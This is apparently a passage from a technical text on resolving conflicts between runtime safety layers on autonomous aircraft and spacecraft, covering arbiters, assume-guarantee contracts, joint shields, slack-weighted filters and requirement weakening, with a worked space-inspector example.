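Aircraft designers have faced the same problem as they added automatic protection against more kinds of danger. Hook and Skoog's 2020 presentation, *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, traces NASA's work from the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system to combinations with other safety functions. Research on the F-16 system began in the mid-1980s. The US Air Force introduced it on its F-16s in 2014 and 2015, and the F-35 fleet received it in late 2019. By 2020, NASA credited the system with saving nine lives.

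A system that avoids other aircraft must be coordinated with one that avoids the ground. Diving may be the best way to avoid another aircraft, but at low altitude it can cause a collision with the ground. NASA's Expandable Variable-Autonomy Architecture therefore combines ground-collision avoidance, air-collision avoidance, airspace boundaries and emergency landing in one network for uncrewed aircraft.

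Each monitor in the network sends a manoeuvre request and the consequence of ignoring it. A selector called the "Moral Compass" picks the request with the highest consequence. Its rules specify when safety takes priority over the mission and when protecting people takes priority over saving the aircraft. Another program translates the chosen manoeuvre into autopilot commands. The presentation doesn't give the consequence values that would rank a ground collision against a mid-air collision.

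Ranking by consequence doesn't account for how soon each danger will arrive. A severe danger an hour away could outrank a milder one seconds away, unless each monitor delays its request until it has to act. The 2017 edition of the ASTM standard recommended that designers with several backups consider the aircraft's state, the likely outcomes and the different recovery times when setting priorities.

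Hook and Skoog prefer several simple monitors to one large one because simple monitors are more robust and easier to verify. They also add a second switch for degraded data or equipment, so the safety monitors can keep working in an emergency. On the inspector, a similar design would leave the collision override running while safe mode handled the frozen attitude sensor.

The 2021 ASTM standard gives little guidance on separate systems that compete for control. It allows a vehicle to have several runtime assurance systems only if their outputs are independent, meaning that they don't compete to supply the same data. The standard was written for aircraft, but the inspector example shows why that test may be too narrow. If the override sends thrust commands and safe mode opens a separate power switch, a designer could judge the two outputs independent because they are different data, even though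 both control the same thrusters.

### Contracts between layers

Engineers can design the layers' responses to be compatible instead of having the system choose between them during operation. An assume-guarantee contract states what a layer assumes about the rest of the vehicle and what it guarantees in return. The engineers then check that some other part of the vehicle guarantees each assumption. Schierman's *Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy* suggests writing the contracts in linear temporal logic, a formal language for rules about time.

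The inspector's contracts might look like this.

| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Collision override | The thrusters work until the inspector has stopped | The inspector stops outside the surface, within 25 seconds of a request |
| Safe mode | The inspector stops within 30 seconds of a request | The thrusters stay on until then, after which the panels turn to the Sun |
| Power system | The panels face the Sun within 120 seconds of the low-power signal | The battery lasts until then |

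In the worked case, the attitude fault now makes safe mode request a stop at 10 metres. The inspector stops 3.75 metres from the surface after 25 seconds, and the thrusters go off. The contracts also show that a third part of the vehicle, the low-power monitor, has to signal while the battery still has two minutes of charge, because stopping and turning can take up to 115 seconds.

The override and safe mode now depend on each other, so the engineers have to check that the argument isn't circular. If each contract assumed that the other layer would brake, both contracts could be true even if the inspector never braked. The contracts in the table avoid this because safe mode keeps the thrusters on without waiting for the override to act.

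A contract covers only the connections its writers know about. The start-up current that tripped Lunar Flashlight's under-voltage lock-out, for example, would have to be written into the contracts. A thruster failure would also invalidate the override's guarantee, so the vehicle needs to monitor important assumptions and have a response for when one of them fails.

### One shield for all the rules

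A joint shield combines the rules of all the safety layers into a single specification, so the layers don't need a separate way to resolve conflicts. The synthesis program computes one winning region, which is the set of states from which the vehicle can keep following all the rules.

For the inspector, this region would exclude a fast approach on a weak battery. At 0.5 m/s, the inspector needs 115 seconds of power to stop and turn its panels, and at 0.25 m/s it needs 102.5 seconds. The shield would make it turn back or slow down before the battery fell below the level needed at its current speed. To protect against the frozen attitude sensor, the model must also include the possibility that the sensor freezes at any step, and the shield must control the response.

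A joint shield needs a larger model. The collision grid has 12 states. Suppose the power and attitude rules need ten battery levels, eight panel directions and a sensor that either works or has frozen, which makes 160 states. Two separate shields would then cover 172 states in total, while a joint shield would cover all 1,920 combinations.

Carr and colleagues measured how computing time grows for a simulated rover that has to avoid an obstacle without running out of energy. Its position and battery sensors are noisy.

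| States in the full model | One joint shield | Shield computed in parts |
|---|---|---|
| 270 | 6 s | 6 s |
| 641 | 109 s | 24 s |
| 1,201 | 816 s | 150 s |
| 4,609 | Timed out | 860 s |

Between the first and third rows, the model grows by a factor of about 4.4 and the joint shield's computing time by a factor of 136. Much of this is due to the noisy sensors, so a joint shield for a vehicle with accurate sensors would need much less computing time.

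Computing the shield in parts saves time, but the parts can conflict, just as separate safety layers can. Carr and colleagues prove that actions permitted by every part never lead to a forbidden state, but this result does not guarantee that any such action exists. Engineers who split the inspector's shield into a collision part and a power part would still have to prove that the two are compatible.

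A joint shield must also be recomputed whenever one of its rules changes, which is awkward when separate teams or companies supply the layers.

### Letting one rule give way

When no command satisfied every rule, the STARS filter relaxed some rules and penalised the shortfalls. Slack variables measured the shortfalls, and the weights on these variables determined which rule the filter relaxed.

Suppose the override requires a braking deceleration b of at least 0.02 m/s², and safe mode requires zero. With slack variables s₁ and s₂ and weights w₁ and w₂, the filter solves this problem:

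- Minimise w₁s₁² + w₂s₂²
- subject to b ≥ 0.02 − s₁ and 0 ≤ b ≤ s₂.

The solution is b = 0.02 × w₁/(w₁ + w₂). If the weights are equal, the inspector brakes at half strength and needs 12.5 metres to stop. Starting from 7.5 metres away, it breaks both rules by crossing the surface at about 0.32 m/s with its thrusters still firing. If the collision rule has 99 times the weight of the other rule, the inspector brakes at 99 per cent of full strength and stops after 6.31 metres.

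Even with a large weight, the filter can still violate the important rule slightly. To prevent this, it can first make the collision shortfall as small as possible, then reduce the safe-mode shortfall without increasing the collision shortfall. This is called a lexicographic ranking, and *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) applies it to motion planning. With this ranking, the inspector would brake at full strength.

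However, the ranking only determines which rule to relax at the current moment, so it can't prevent a crossing once every available command leads to one. It also works only if safe mode's requirement is written as a rule inside the filter. If safe mode can cut off the thrusters directly, the filter's choice has no effect.

### Weakening requirements as little as possible

When two features conflict, Chu and colleagues' method keeps both running and looks for the smallest relaxation of their requirements that lets them work together. They tested it on a simulated drone.

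Signal temporal logic can express requirements on how measured values behave over time. Each requirement has a robustness value, which is positive when the vehicle meets the requirement and negative when it doesn't. For example, suppose a drone must stay above 5 metres for two seconds, and its heights at 0, 1 and 2 seconds are 6, 3 and 5.5 metres. The robustness is −2 because the drone's lowest height is 2 metres below the limit.

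The program can weaken this requirement by lowering the height limit or by shortening the time for which the limit applies. If the limit applies only at the start, the robustness rises to 1. The program can weaken a requirement to do something eventually by extending the deadline. Users set the maximum change to each requirement and can forbid any change to those they consider critical.

When two features issue commands that affect the same part of the environment, a resolver uses a model of the drone and its surroundings to predict the effects of possible commands. A solver then searches simultaneously for a series of commands and a pair of weakened requirements, keeping the total weakening as small as possible. If the solver finds no solution within the limits, the resolver falls back on one feature's command.

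The group built four features on PX4, an open-source drone autopilot, and tested them in two pairs.

| Feature | Original requirement | Weakest version allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery planner | Fly fast enough to deliver an organ on time | No change allowed |
| Safe landing | Land when the battery is below 40 per cent | Land when it is below 20 per cent |
| Runaway enforcer | Stay more than 10 units from a pursuing drone | Stay more than 2 units away |
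| Boundary enforcer | If within 20 units of the map's edge, get back beyond 20 within a second | Get back beyond 2 units |

For each pair, the group generated 25 random scenarios and ran each one twice with weakening, using a different fallback each time, and twice with fixed priority, ranking a different feature first each time. Weakening gave a higher average robustness over both requirements than fixed priority did. In the delivery scenarios the average was still negative for both methods, because landing and flying on to the hospital are so different that a compromise between them has limited benefit.

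This comparison somewhat favours weakening, because the score averages both requirements and weakening is designed to limit the loss across both. Fixed priority did better on the requirement it ranked first, as one would expect.

Chu and colleagues had also predicted that weakening would give a stronger guarantee of the minimum requirements, but the results did not support this. In the worst boundary case, robustness was −22.26 with weakening, compared with −46.26 with fixed priority. The drone sometimes reached positions from which it could no longer avoid the boundary, so the solver had no solution. They conclude that fixed priority may be better for critical functions such as emergency braking, where even a small loss of performance is unacceptable.

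For the inspector, engineers could therefore forbid any change to the collision rule and allow the resolver to delay safe mode by up to 30 seconds. The resolver has to start as soon as safe mode makes its request, because the thrusters would already be off if it waited for the override to issue a command.

The solver can also choose an unsafe delay if its planning horizon is too short. Suppose it plans 60 seconds ahead, starting 10 metres from the surface, and finds that the shortest acceptable delay before safe mode is 20 seconds of braking. The inspector then has 4 metres left and drifts at 0.1 m/s with its thrusters off, so it reaches the surface just as the 60 seconds end. Engineers can prevent this by also requiring the inspector to be at rest before safe mode starts, which increases the delay to 25 seconds.

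The solver averaged 0.28 seconds on a six-core computer, within the drone's half-second control period. An average is not enough for a safety argument, and the study tested only two features at once.

*Integrating Graceful Degradation and Recovery through Requirement-driven Adaptation* (2024) later extended the approach by strengthening requirements again when conditions improve, so that a vehicle doesn't stay in a degraded state longer than necessary. *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation* (2026) describes a drone planner that can relax selected task goals when no plan satisfies them all.

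*Counterexample-Guided Interval Weakening* (2026) covers only time limits. Its method could weaken 19 of the 62 requirements for an autonomous drone, and few or none in several other case studies. One suitable requirement was that a ventilator keep running for a set time after a power failure. If a degraded ventilator can't meet that time, the method calculates how long the ventilator is still guaranteed to run. A similar calculation would help the inspector's operators, who need to know how late safe mode might start after a battery cell fails.

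### Tests aimed at interference

Every scheme above depends on someone knowing which responses can conflict. Single-fault tests won't reveal these conflicts, so engineers need tests in which responses overlap.

One method is to inject faults in pairs, in both orders and with different delays. For 12 responses and ten delays this takes 1,320 runs, which may be too many for flight hardware. Engineers can choose which pairs to test first by listing what each response needs and what it changes. Safe mode changes the thrusters' power supply, which the override needs, so this pair should be among the first tested. The list won't include connections that nobody has noticed, so some of the hardware tests should use pairs chosen at random.

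Engineers should also trigger each response at different points while another is under way. For example, the inspector might start braking at 7.5 metres, and safe mode might cut off the thrusters before it finishes.

| Safe mode starts after | Remaining speed | Remaining distance | Time until the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s of braking | 0.3 m/s | 3.5 m | 12 s |
| 20 s | 0.1 m/s | 1.5 m | 15 s |
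| 24 s | 0.02 m/s | 1.26 m | 63 s |

If the test ends a minute after safe mode starts, the last case passes even though the inspector is about to cross. The test must therefore check whether the final state is safe, as well as whether anything has gone wrong so far.

Engineers should test resets from every mode, because a restart can discard a correct setting or interrupt a response. Suppose the inspector's computer takes ten seconds to restart and the thrusters are off meanwhile. At 0.5 m/s, the inspector travels 5 metres before it can brake, so it can't safely restart within 11.25 metres of the surface. A reset test with the inspector at rest would not show this. The engineers should also change a setting during operation, reset the computer and check which value it loads.

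### One arbiter or independent layers

A central arbiter prevents conflicts, but it can block every response if it fails. To compare these risks, suppose the collision monitor signals on one approach in 100, and both it and the power monitor signal on one in 10,000. Without an arbiter, the inspector crosses the surface whenever both signal. An arbiter prevents these crossings but wrongly blocks a fraction q of the override's requests.

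If the arbiter blocks a fraction q of requests, it causes a crossing on q/100 of all approaches, so it reduces the risk if q is below 1 per cent. If it blocks one request in 1,000, crossings become ten times rarer. If a learned controller's fast approaches make both monitors signal on one approach in 500, the arbiter reduces the risk even if it blocks nearly a fifth of requests. An arbiter is therefore more valuable on a vehicle whose monitors often signal together.

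This calculation assumes the arbiter always chooses correctly when it works. A wrong ranking would cause the same mistake every time, and a shared software fault could make the arbiter fail just when several monitors signal. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the safety components must meet the same assurance level as the function they protect. If that function is critical to safety, the arbiter needs the most demanding verification, which is a good reason to keep it small.

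Making safety layers independent of the main controller is easier to justify than making them independent of each other. Ancel (2024) reports NASA flight tests on small drones in which the safety software ran independently of an unassured autopilot and could carry out a contingency automatically or through a pilot. A fault in the autopilot therefore need not disable the safety software. Separating safety layers from each other has the same advantage, but only until they need the same actuator.

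Designers can combine the two approaches by giving the vehicle a way to act if the arbiter stops working. In one of the ASTM standard's examples, a safety system protects an aircraft from its learning autopilot, and the pilot can still disengage the autopilot or take the controls. The inspector has no pilot, but its thruster electronics could carry out the override's last command if the arbiter sent no valid selection for a second. This would add a second to the delay before braking, making it two seconds in all. If the network accelerated the inspector during that time, the override would have to act at 8.33 metres instead of 7.27.

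The fallback protects against an arbiter that has stopped, but not against one that keeps sending the wrong selection. To handle the wrong selection, the electronics could refuse any command to switch off the thrusters while the inspector is moving towards the target. This rule needs a separate speed measurement. It also needs a time limit, because a faulty speed sensor could otherwise keep the thrusters on until the battery is empty.
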